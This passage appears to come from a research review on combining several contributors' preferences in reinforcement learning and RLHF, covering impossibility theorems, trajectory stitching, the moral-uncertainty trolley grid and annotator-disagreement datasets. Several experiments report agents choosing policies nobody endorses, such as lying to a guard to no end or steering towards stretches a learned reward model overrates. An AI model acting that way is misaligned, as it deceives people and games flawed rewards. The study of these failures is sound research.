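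A third way of planning assumes that all later actions will be random. It also removes the attractors, and in the two-goal example it gives staying a total of about 0.86, so the agent moves. But random steps are dangerous near a drop, so an agent that plans this way may avoid crossing a safe bridge.

A human annotator's label doesn't show which future the person had in mind, as with annotator A's high rating for collecting personal data. Developers could show annotators what the current policy would do next, but would have to collect new judgments as the policy changed.

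### When contributors discount the future differently

Empathic planning assumes that every contributor has the same discount factor. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) drops that assumption in an example where an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 on the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 on the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

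| Plan | Combined value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and puts off work for another day. It ends up playing every day, the lowest-ranked of these four plans. (Working once and then playing for ever would be lower still, at 0.80.)

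This policy is incoherent, since each day's choice defeats the plan it was based on. But a person who cared only about play would endorse it fully, because endless play is the best possible plan by the play objective alone. For the same reason, the policy is not Pareto-dominated.

But the same kind of replanning can hurt everyone. Suppose an agent works for two people, one impatient (γ = 0.5) and one patient (γ = 0.9). There are three offers, and each would pay out on Tuesday. Offer 1 is open only on Monday, and Offers 2 and 3 are open only on Tuesday.

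| | Impatient person's payoff | Patient person's payoff | Sum as valued on Monday | Sum as valued on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | no longer open |
| Offer 2 | 0 | 12 | 10.8 | 12 |
| Offer 3 | 9 | 4 | 8.1 | 13 |

On Monday the agent turns down offer 1 because it plans to take offer 2. On Tuesday the impatient person's payoff is no longer discounted, so the agent takes offer 3 instead. Both people would have been better off with offer 1. The mistake resembles the illusion of control, because on Monday the agent assumed it would still choose by Monday's values on Tuesday. An agent that foresaw the change would have compared offer 1 with offer 3 and accepted offer 1.

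### Pitis's theorem

Pitis proves that adjusting the weights or the group's discount factor cannot remove the problem in general. The theorem concerns ways of forming one set of preferences over policies from several people's preferences, or from one person's competing aims. It asks for four things:

- *Rational choice under uncertainty.* Everyone's preferences, and the combined ones, satisfy the standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so that each can take the form of an expected value.
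- *Dynamic consistency.* Today's preferences about tomorrow's actions are the same as tomorrow's.
- *Pareto indifference.* If every individual is indifferent between two options, so is the combined preference.
- *Technical conditions.* The method works for any individual preferences that satisfy the first two requirements, and every individual can make some difference to the result.

If there are at least three different policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two, no method meets all four requirements.

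The proof starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Together, the first and third requirements force the combined value to be a weighted sum of individual values, with fixed weights. Now take two plans that begin with the same action and differ only afterwards. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in their value to persons 1 and 2, as judged after that action. There are two ways to calculate the difference in combined value today. Discounting for each person and then adding gives

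w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

Adding first, and then applying the group's own discount factor γ, gives

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

The two results must be equal. If person 1 is indifferent between the plans, D₁ is zero, so γ must equal γ₂. With another pair of plans, between which person 2 is indifferent, γ must equal γ₁. Both can be true only if the two people have the same discount factor.

In ordinary training, developers avoid the impossibility by applying one discount factor to everyone's judgments. In choosing it, they decide how much delay matters, whatever the contributors think. Pitis leaves open whether there is an "objective" rate that would justify this choice. The theorem matters most for an agent that is supposed to respect differences in patience, such as a household robot that serves a couple.

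### Letting the weights depend on the past

The argument assumes that preferences about the future don't depend on how the agent reached its present situation. Pitis avoids the problem by dropping this assumption and multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. In the work-and-play example, both weights start at 1, and on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Another day of play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned. With the three offers, the agent would stick to offer 2, which isn't Pareto-dominated.

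Rewards that depend on the past in this way are *non-Markovian*. The agent needs to remember only one extra number per objective, not its whole history. But the method commits the agent to the first day's preferences. It also doesn't determine the group's discount factor, and Pitis treats that choice as an ethical question.

As a compromise, Pitis proposes *historical discounting*, which gradually replaces the old weights with current ones. In one calculation, the agent's principals slowly come to value an occasional day of play. If the agent always uses the first day's weights, it plays once and never again, a plan worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. With a setting of 0.9 on a scale from 0 (no memory) to 1 (no updating), it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105 by the same standards. With no memory, the value falls to 2.635. A small departure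 from strict consistency therefore gives later preferences some influence while only slightly reducing the plan's value by the first day's standards.

### The same conflict in economics

Economists had found a closely related impossibility. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, consider a group that must choose one stream of consumption for all its members. In their example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has 0.8. Ten units today are worth a combined 20 to the pair, and fifteen tomorrow are worth 19.5, so they take the ten. If both options move one day later, the totals become 13 and 13.35, so they prefer the fifteen. But when the next day comes, they will prefer the ten again.

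Jackson and Yariv prove that this also happens when values are combined in ways other than adding. Suppose everyone in the group has a different discount factor, and a smooth function represents the group's preferences. If the function respects unanimous preferences and is *time consistent*, so that moving two plans equally far into the future never reverses their ranking, it must match one member's preferences.

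Giving the group an average discount factor can violate unanimity, even though it is the obvious way to get consistency. The numbers below follow one of Jackson and Yariv's examples.

| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Value if γ = 0 | Value if γ = 0.5 | Value if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late | 11 | 4 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early | 12 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

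Suppose a group has two members, with discount factors of 0 and 1. Both prefer "Late" to "Steady". A planner who uses their average, 0.5, chooses "Steady" over "Late", so the choice is Pareto-dominated even though the planner is consistent. Using 0 and 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but the proof also covers less extreme discount factors.

Voting doesn't help either. If a third member with a discount factor of 0.5 joins, majorities prefer "Early" to "Late", "Late" to "Steady", and "Steady" to "Early", a Condorcet cycle. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), extends this finding to non-dictatorial voting methods in general.

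Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency is too demanding. It requires the group both to stick to its plans and to judge the future by the same standard on every date. If the group gives up the single standard, it can still stick to its plans without a dictator by multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period. This is also Pitis's rule. Constantine and Patience would then wait for the fifteen units, as they had planned, but after ten days Patience's weight would be about 110 times Constantine's.

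Whether that is fair depends on what the weights are for. Millner and Heal imagine twins, the impatient Ada and the patient Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more than Bertha. A planner who starts afresh with equal weights would have a reason to move money from Bertha to Ada, but one who keeps to the original settlement would leave their money as it is, because Ada has already had the early spending she wanted.

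## Experiments with agents that stitch or combine behaviour

The theorems show that combined behaviour can go wrong. Most experiments with trained agents have instead tested whether an agent with a single goal can join pieces of recorded behaviour into something better than any one recording. A few have combined contributors with different aims or concerns, and some of the resulting agents did things that served none of those contributors.

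### Stitching towards one known goal

Researchers often test stitching in mazes. In Baek and colleagues' hardest test, a simulated four-legged robot has to learn to cross a giant maze from recordings alone, and the recordings cover only short stretches of it.

The method first learns to estimate how many steps separate any two situations. It then groups situations that are a few steps apart, even if they come from different recordings, and links neighbouring groups to make a map. To reach a goal, the agent finds the shortest route on the map and uses a separately trained walking policy to get from one group to the next.

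On a scale from 0 to 100, this agent scored 88.3, while the best earlier method scored 1.0. Each score averages four training runs, with 50 attempts at each of five goals. When the recordings contained longer journeys through the same maze, the earlier method scored 67.3 and the new one 77.6. The earlier method therefore struggled mainly with stitching, not with the size of the maze. The quality of the pieces also mattered, since building the map from only the most efficient 8 per cent of recorded situations raised the new agent's score from 75.3 to 88.3.

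Other methods generate the missing connections and add them to the training data. Hepburn and Montana (2022) used a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. DiffStitch (2024) used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It joins recordings at points that are close together in a straight line, but a wall may stand between them. *ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured distance in steps instead, and used a learned model of the robot's movements to guide each connection towards movements the robot could make.

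Yu and colleagues tested the generated trajectories with two standard learning algorithms on mazes and object-handling tasks, with eight training runs per task. The average score rose from 36.1 to 45.5 with one algorithm and from 55.5 to 65.7 with the other. DiffStitch raised the averages to only 39.0 and 58.9, and lowered scores on some tasks. The choice of joining points made a large difference. On four of the harder tasks, the average score was 36.8 with their own method of choosing them and 25.9 with an older method based on straight-line distance. In the giant maze, one of the algorithms scored 0 with or without stitching.

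These agents clearly outperform the recorded behaviour, but the experiments measured only the reward for completing the task, not whether anyone approved of how it was done. That reward is a reasonable substitute for approval when there is a single agreed goal. The recorded robots were often heading for different places, but a stretch of corridor is useful whatever the destination. The robot's current position and posture also contain everything that matters for the rest of the run, unlike the description "report drafted" in "collect, then publish".

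### Stitching with a reward learned from people

A reward model learned from annotators' comparisons can be wrong in places, and stitching can lead an agent to those places. Tu and colleagues illustrate this with the graph behind the earlier example of walks in a park. Suppose the recorded walks also include one from the north gate through a garden to the library, worth 2.5 in total. Going from the north gate to the square earns nothing, and going from the square to the library is really worth 2, so the garden route is better. But the reward model values that second stretch at 3. Without discounting, an agent that follows Q-values will go through the square, because it expects 3 instead of 2.5.

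The annotators' comparisons do not reveal the mistake. The overrated stretch appears in only one recorded walk, which starts at the south gate and won both of its comparisons, so scoring that walk even higher contradicts neither label. No annotator compared the stitched walk with anything, because it was not in the recordings. If all the annotators care about the true reward, they would all prefer the garden route, so the agent's choice is Pareto-dominated even though it is consistent with every label.

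Tu and colleagues assumed the error in this example, but they also tested a remedy on real preference data. Their method, DTR, starts by imitating recorded runs with high total rewards. It then gradually gives Q-values more influence, so that most stitching happens close to behaviour that has already done well. Crowdsourced annotators compared pairs of clips of simulated robots, and the reward models were trained on these comparisons. The table gives average scores for four of the methods.

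| Method | How the agent learns | Walking and running (9 datasets) | Robot hand (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pb-DT | Imitates recorded runs | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| Pb-IQL | Uses Q-values | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| Pb-QT | Combines the two | 78.3 | 41.1 |
| DTR | Combines the two, with Q-values phased in | 82.9 | 49.1 |

On the walking and running tasks, both combined methods did better than imitation or Q-values alone. On the robot hand, only DTR had a clear lead. This fits the idea that stitching is useful but needs restraint. However, the scores don't measure how many bad stitches each agent made, and some of DTR's advantage comes from something other than stitching. Its walking and running average fell to 79.6 when Tu and colleagues kept the influence of Q-values constant, and to 80.3 when they removed its method of rescaling and averaging several reward models, which isn't directly related to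 stitching.

The scores in the table measure performance on the benchmark tasks, not the annotators' opinion of the trained agents. An annotator who preferred one clip of a running robot to another might still dislike the gait the agent eventually learned. Testing this would require showing the annotators complete runs by the trained agent.

### The guard and the trolley

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes a small experiment in which the contributors are two ethical theories, rather than people, that conflict over what the agent should do. Each theory's voting weight is its *credence*, the degree to which the agent's designer believes it, and the two credences add up to 100 per cent.

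The setting is a simple grid in which a runaway trolley is heading for X people. The agent can stop it by pushing a large man onto the tracks, but a guard protects the man, so the agent has to lie to the guard first. One theory, utilitarianism, counts the people harmed. It gives lying a value of 0, pushing −1 and letting the trolley hit the group −X. The other theory is a form of deontology, which judges actions by rules. It gives lying −0.5 and pushing −4, but letting the trolley run on costs nothing, because the agent has not caused that harm. The totals for the three possible courses of action are:

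| | Do nothing | Lie and push | Lie only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −X | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | 0 | −4.5 | −0.5 |

If X is greater than 1, lying and pushing is best according to utilitarianism, while doing nothing is best according to deontology. "Lie only" is incoherent and pointless under both theories, since the agent deceives the guard to make the push possible and then lets the trolley hit the group anyway. It is also weakly Pareto-dominated by doing nothing, which is better according to deontology and equally good according to utilitarianism.

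Ecoffet and Lehman varied X from 1 to 10 and the credence in deontology from 0 to 100 per cent, with a single training run for each method. When each theory's values came from ordinary Q-learning, the agent chose "lie only" for many combinations of credence and stakes because of the illusion of control.

A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose X is 4, both theories have equal credence, and the agent just adds up their values.

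1. Utilitarianism values lying at −1, because it assumes the agent will then push. Deontology values lying at −0.5, because it assumes the agent will not. The sum is −1.5.
2. Not lying has a sum of −4, so the agent lies.
3. The agent now compares pushing, with a sum of −5, to not pushing, with a sum of −4. It doesn't push.

The agent lies because the utilitarian value of lying assumes that a push will follow, while the other theory's value assumes that none will. If both values are instead calculated for the policy the agent will actually follow, the utilitarian value of lying is −4, since no push is coming. The sum for lying becomes −4.5, and the agent does nothing. With six people on the track, the same method would lead it to lie and push.

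The real experiment was more complicated because the theories have no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman divided each theory's values by a measure of their typical variation, so that larger numbers alone would not give a theory more influence. With *Variance-Sarsa*, their version that learns values for the policy actually followed, "lie only" disappeared except in rare cases, which they attribute to slightly unstable training.

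They also tried *Nash voting*, in which each theory has a fixed budget of votes for the whole run and learns how to use it against the other. It avoided "lie only" almost as well, but the bad outcome returned when they made large votes use up a disproportionate share of the budget. Nash voting also had trouble with compromise. In a different trolley problem without a guard, the agent could divert the trolley towards two people, which was the middle option for both theories when the main track held more than two. Apart from small irregularities, Nash voting never chose this option and instead followed the preference of the theory with the higher credence. Variance-Sarsa did choose it when the credences were fairly close. Diverting the trolley is unmatched, since neither theory puts it first, but unlike "lie only" it is not Pareto-dominated.

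Variance-Sarsa also had a weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. The agent never took it, but having it available often changed the agent's decision from switching the trolley's track to doing nothing. The −300 made utilitarianism's values vary more, and Variance-Sarsa divides by that variation, so utilitarianism's votes on everything else became weaker. This violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem.

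The exact range of credences that leads to each outcome is uncertain, because Ecoffet and Lehman used only one run per method and their results sometimes did not settle during training. When that happened, they published the plot they judged most representative instead of the final one. The mechanism is more certain because it follows from the payoffs.

Those payoffs also show what each contributor thinks of the whole run, so there was no need to ask. Human annotators' labels usually don't include this information.

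### Pac-Boy

In 2017, Laroche and colleagues tested the illusion of control in a larger game, though like the trolley experiment, this is an early result in a simple grid. Pac-Boy moves through an 11-by-11 maze where each of 75 spots has a 50% chance of holding fruit. It earns 1 point for each piece of fruit and loses 10 each time one of two randomly moving ghosts touches it. A game ends when the fruit is gone or after 300 steps. Collecting all the fruit without touching a ghost would earn 37.5 points on average, while random play scores about −80.

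Each possible piece of fruit and each ghost had its own advisor. About 40 advisors were active at the start of a typical game, and the agent chose the action with the highest sum of their Q-values. Laroche and colleagues trained it for a million steps and regularly tested it on 80 games.

The results depended on what the advisors assumed about later moves:

| Advisors' assumption | Discount factor | Result |
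|---|---|---|
| The agent will follow my advice | 0.9 | Went to the centre and stood still until a ghost came close |
| The agent will follow my advice | 0.4 | Near-optimal score |
| The agent will move at random | 0.9 | Kept too far from ghosts and rarely collected all the fruit |
| The agent will follow the combined advice | 0.9 | Near-optimal score, with some trouble collecting the last pieces |

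The standstill is the attractor that the mathematics predicts. The agent avoided ghosts perfectly, so it had not failed to learn the game, but it scored barely better than a simple learning method with no advisors.

A low discount factor solved the problem because going for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this task. The low discount factor worked less reliably when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, since an agent that heavily discounts the future has trouble detecting distant fruit. Advisors that predicted the combined policy did better even when the variance of their noise was 100 times as large.

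Dividing a task among separate advisors can make learning easier, which is a good reason to use them even though their combined policy may be bad. In a smaller fruit-collecting task with only 1,000 training examples, a neural network learned the advisors' separate values much more easily than the value of the best overall plan.

Pac-Boy's advisors split a single reward, so the same final score measures success for all of them. The standstill therefore shows that disagreement about the next step is enough to cause trouble, even when the advisors share a goal. The experiment measured that score and used videos to show how the agent behaved. It did not test approval separately, but an agent that leaves fruit uneaten while it waits is failing the fruit advisors.

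### Simulated groups of annotators

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to chatbot training. It used 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20, programmed to prefer concise answers of 20 to 35 words, detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, or technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85 per cent of the time. They made 971 comparisons of answers to 20 prompts.

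The researchers fitted one reward model to everybody's comparisons. They then sorted the comparisons into three clusters automatically, without using the true group labels, and fitted a separate model to each cluster. They held back a quarter of the raters to test how often the models predicted the preferred answer.

| Group | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
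| Best-predicted group | 56.2% | 73.1% |
| Worst-predicted group | 40.3% | 63.5% |

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling lets majority preferences dominate and serves minorities poorly. Their experiment can't support this, because all three groups, including the one they call the majority, had 20 members. Something else must explain why the pooled model predicted one group better, perhaps the way the model represented the answers.

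The pooled accuracy of 46.9 per cent is also no better than chance. The test set had roughly 240 comparisons, so chance alone could easily move a result three percentage points away from 50. This suggests that the single model learned almost nothing about the raters as a whole. Conflicting tastes could cause that, but so could the model's design, which is very simple and, unlike the clustering method, does not take the length of an answer as a direct input.

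The separate models' better results show that the data contained preferences the pooled model missed. They don't show that training a chatbot with the pooled model would produce one that nobody endorses, because the researchers never trained a chatbot. A chatbot that always wrote about 50 words, for example, would give the technical group the length it wanted but might disappoint the other two. The raters were programs, so each group could easily have judged a trained chatbot's answers.

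### Merging the weights of trained models

Developers can also combine contributors after training by averaging the models themselves. A neural network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, started with several copies of one language model and trained each copy on a different reward. They then averaged the copies' weights, number by number. If one copy's weights are θ₁ and another's are θ₂, the merged model has the weights

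(1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

where λ is between 0 and 1. Developers can choose λ afterwards, to suit a particular user, without training another model.

Rame and colleagues argue that averaging the weights of two copies of a network produces sensible behaviour because the copies start from the same weights and stay close to them during training. Averaging fails for networks trained from scratch, whose weights can end up in very different arrangements.

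One test used two copies of LLaMA-7b, a language model with seven billion weights, trained to summarize news. One specialist was trained with a reward model that favoured complete summaries, and the other with a reward model that favoured factually accurate ones. As λ changed, the merged models moved smoothly between the two specialists. On each reward, a merged model scored higher than the corresponding average of the specialists' scores. Neither specialist beat it on both rewards, so neither Pareto-dominated it.

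The merged models were also about as good as models trained on a mixture of the two rewards, a method that requires a new training run for each mixture. On a measure of the whole range of trade-offs, where lower is better, merging scored 0.367 and mixture training 0.340 for news summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, merging scored slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186. Rame and colleagues also averaged four copies of a chatbot, each trained on a different reward model, and again obtained a good compromise.

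These results are encouraging for composite policies, but in the language tests, reward models scored the merged summaries, and the people whose preferences had trained those models did not evaluate them. The scores are also averages over many texts, so a merged model can score well on both completeness and accuracy and still produce some summaries that both reward models score below a specialist's version.

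## Data from human annotators

Researchers could read the verdicts of Pac-Boy's advisors and the two ethical theories directly from their payoffs, but human annotators provide only labels. Labels can show that annotators disagree and that a majority label hides dissent. Under the right conditions, they can also show that no annotator holds all the views in the combined labels. Most studies of real annotators show only disagreement and hidden minorities, partly because ordinary datasets can't show more.

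### Disagreement and hidden minorities

PRISM, the 75-country study from 2024 cited in *Hidden Consensus*, is still one of the broadest records of how people differ over chatbots. Its participants rated chatbots that are now several generations old, so the ratings are a poor guide to what people think of current systems. Because participants rated replies in their own conversations, different people also seldom judged the same reply.

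When several people judge the same pair of answers, they often disagree about which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs of answers with three to five annotators per pair. In 24 per cent of the pairs, annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied where such disagreement occurs in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. Annotators disagreed about 950 posts in the test set. For 405 of these (42.6 per cent), they chose only "hateful" and "offensive", so they agreed that the post was bad but not how bad. For the other 545, at least one annotator labelled the post normal. Annotators disagreed about 67.9 per cent of the posts labelled offensive, 50.5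 per cent of those labelled hateful and 35.5 per cent of those labelled normal.

A language model trained on the majority labels classified about 80 per cent of the undisputed posts correctly, but only 58 per cent of the disputed ones. When it confused hateful posts with offensive ones, its confidence still averaged 71 per cent. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that majority voting presents a contested judgment as fact, and that the model learns this false certainty.

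Some annotators are repeatedly in the minority. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compares individual annotators' labels with the majority labels in eight tasks. In a sentiment task, about a third of the annotators, more than 450 people, had very low agreement with the majority.

These findings matter for fairness, but they don't show that nobody holds the combined view. When a HateXplain post has a majority label, at least two of its three annotators chose that label.

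### When people accept several answers

An annotator who has to choose one answer may also find the others acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants accepted or rejected each one separately. On 85 prompts, or 79 per cent, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. A system that learns only the most popular answer would discard the other accepted answers.

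The researchers argue that the discarded answers often reflect a different cultural or practical viewpoint. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The participants' written reasons support this interpretation in some cases, but the figure of 79 per cent does not, because random judgments would produce a similar figure. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 per cent. If each judgment had been a random draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80 per cent of the prompts would have had two or more answers with majority approval.

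In the same data, participants approved of the most widely accepted answer to each prompt in 286 of 321 judgments, or 89 per cent, by the study's counts. On every prompt but one, at least two of the three participants approved of the winning answer, so all three rejected it on at most one prompt. A chatbot whose composite policy was to give these answers might match nobody's favourites and still be acceptable to most people most of the time. However, the approval rate would probably be lower among people who had no part in choosing the winners, and nobody judged whether the answers to different prompts fitted together.

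### How much of the disagreement is noise

Perhaps much of the disagreement among annotators comes from mistakes rather than different preferences. Annotators may misread a question, click carelessly or make up an opinion because the form requires one. If so, a composite policy that conflicts with some of every annotator's labels might conflict only with the mistaken ones.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who contradicted themselves. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. How often this happens is less clear. When one person rated two nearly identical items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) in the paper's main results, but in 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55 per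 cent) in a robustness check.

The researchers also used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. The two ratings a person gave a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

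Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and compared the panels' majority labels with those from the full pool. According to their appendix, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the label for 17 of 150 prompts (11 per cent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 (7 per cent). The 18.6 per cent figure seems to be the sum of the two, so removing inconsistent annotators probably changes the label for closer to 11 per cent of prompts. PluriHarms also favours borderline prompts, whose labels change easily.

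The paper's measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But prompts on the same theme range from mild to severe, so someone who rates a mild privacy question at 10 and a dangerous one at 90 may look inconsistent while making the distinction the task asks for. This weakens another of the paper's findings, that the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average.

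Other researchers have found careless annotators by different methods. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people rate 350 chatbot conversations (DICES-350) and removed 19 of the raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The training method in *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability. On MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, it judged most annotators reliable and gave less weight to the labels of a sizeable group. But a method that looks for one right answer can mistake people who consistently hold a minority view for careless workers. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, warns that projects can achieve high agreement scores by removing the people who disagree.

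There is also good evidence that much of the disagreement is not random. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that led them to their labels. Among pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58 per cent had more than half of their combined highlighted words in common, and some highlighted exactly the same words. These pairs evidently focused on the same passage and judged it differently. That makes careless reading a less likely explanation, though a person whose standard shifts from day to day could produce the same pattern. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to rule out noise.

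PluriHarms provides a stronger test, because random errors can't be predicted from a person's other answers. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when given the group's average ratings instead. Individual differences are therefore partly stable, although some of the improvement may come from habits in using the scale, such as giving high numbers to everything.

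Random labeling errors make it less likely that any annotator matches the majority on every item, so a simple count of mismatches with the composite policy exaggerates real differences. These errors can also produce the voting pattern behind the doctrinal paradox even when all annotators hold the same considered view. A convincing study would therefore ask annotators some questions twice and check whether their labels differ more from the composite than from their own earlier answers.

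### Looking for a whole that nobody holds

To find a combination that no annotator holds, researchers need to have the same people judge several parts and to record who gave each answer. Many open datasets don't meet these requirements. As *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes, diverse annotators may each rate a different set of responses.

Every annotator in PluriHarms rated all 150 prompts, and *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset in which 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answered all 1,020 questions about social attitudes. Anyone with these data could check whether any one person agrees with the majority on every question. Almost certainly nobody does, just as no voter in Los Angeles County had voted for the whole outcome on 28 propositions. If a person sided with the majority 90 per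 cent of the time, independently on each prompt, the chance of doing so on all 150 PluriHarms prompts would be about one in seven million. Finding no such person would show only that no annotator gave the same answers as the composite, not that none would endorse it.

Checking pairs of prompts, such as a mild and a severe version of the same request, would not reveal a contradiction either, because majorities can contradict each other only when at least three judgments are linked, for example when several criteria lead to an overall verdict.

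The MultiPref dataset contains 10,461 comparisons between two answers, each judged by four of 227 annotators, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Each annotator says which answer is more helpful, more truthful and less harmful, and which they prefer overall. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether separate criteria add up to something annotators reject. Its rule picks an answer if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Using an annotator's own criterion scores, the rule contradicted that annotator's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6 per cent. Using the average scores of the other three annotators, it contradicted that choice in 780 of the same cases, or 28.8 per cent.

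The low figure is more evidence against pure noise, although some annotators may have picked a favourite first and then scored the criteria to match. The high figure shows that a verdict built from other people's scores often differs from an individual's own. Replacing an annotator's scores with those of just one other annotator had a similar effect, so averaging was not the cause. But Pan and colleagues tested one annotator at a time, and did not count how often the majority view on each criterion led to an answer that most or all of the annotators disliked overall.

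In MultiPref's panels of four, a majority could prefer answer A on every criterion while a majority chooses B overall. This would happen if three annotators each preferred A on two criteria but chose B because of the third, with a different deciding criterion for each, and the fourth preferred A throughout. A would then win every criterion by three votes to one and lose the overall vote by the same margin. Rejection by all four is much less likely. If A wins all three criteria by at least three to one, its support on each is above Nehring's two-thirds threshold, so at least one annotator prefers A on all of them. Such an annotator almost always chooses A overall, as the 0.6 per cent figure shows. Unanimous rejection is more likely if the system accepts a tie on one criterion.

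DICES-350 is better suited to finding unanimous rejection. All its raters judged every conversation on 16 safety criteria, and Aroyo and colleagues count a conversation as unsafe for a rater who answers "yes" to at least one question. If each member of a panel says "yes" to a different question, majority votes on the questions will rate the conversation safe although every member judged it unsafe, as with the agent that failed to alert its operator. All 104 remaining raters are unlikely to agree, since only about a third of individual verdicts were "unsafe". But researchers could draw thousands of panels of three or five, the usual size in annotation projects, and count how often this happens. The count would assume that each rater considers one "yes" enough to make a conversation unsafe, because Aroyo and colleagues calculate the overall verdict instead of asking raters for it.

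No published study appears to report either of these counts. HUMAINE, a larger dataset with four criteria and an overall winner, leaves out participant identifiers, so researchers can't trace one person's judgments across comparisons. There are calculations of how often contradictions should occur under various assumptions, but no measured rate for human annotators.

### Asking the contributors

Even a complete count would concern labels, not the behaviour of a trained agent. A direct test would build the composite policy and show it to the people whose judgments went into it. For an agent that prepares reports, the test could work like this:

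1. Fifteen contributors judge separate steps, as in ordinary annotation. For a set of tasks, each also describes the complete run they would want and any combination of actions they would forbid.
2. Developers train one policy on the pooled judgments of steps and another on judgments of complete runs. They also have an agent carry out each contributor's own plan.
3. The contributors watch complete runs in random order, without knowing where each one came from.
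4. For every run, they say whether they accept it and which of the other runs on the same task they would prefer.
5. Some runs appear again a week later, to show how often people change their minds.

The answers would show directly whether all 15 annotators reject the composite's behaviour on a task, and whether that behaviour is Pareto-dominated. If a rejected run contains a combination of steps that everyone had forbidden, such as collecting personal data and then publishing it, the fault lies in how the steps fit together. Runs of the contributors' own plans provide a baseline, since people may dislike their own plan once they see an agent carry it out. If they reject those runs as often as the composite's, combining judgments is not the main problem.

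Researchers should ask contributors to judge the assembled policy as a whole, rather than infer their verdicts from their ratings of steps or leave the question to a language model. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked six models whether chatbot conversations broke a set of rules. A model's verdict on the whole set conflicted with its rule-by-rule verdicts in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of cases with two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent with 57. People may not behave in the same way, but these conflicts are a reason not to infer their verdict on the whole from their verdicts on the parts.

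If everyone would reject the same 1 per cent of runs, a random sample of 50 runs would include none of them about 60 per cent of the time. The test should therefore include extra runs in which consecutive steps follow different contributors' judgments. The results for these runs should be reported separately, because they would exaggerate how often problems occur in normal use. The wording of the question should also fit the contributor's role. Someone who was applying a company's guidelines can say whether a run follows them, but may answer differently when asked whether they personally approve.

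## Whether a policy that nobody endorses is thereby a bad one

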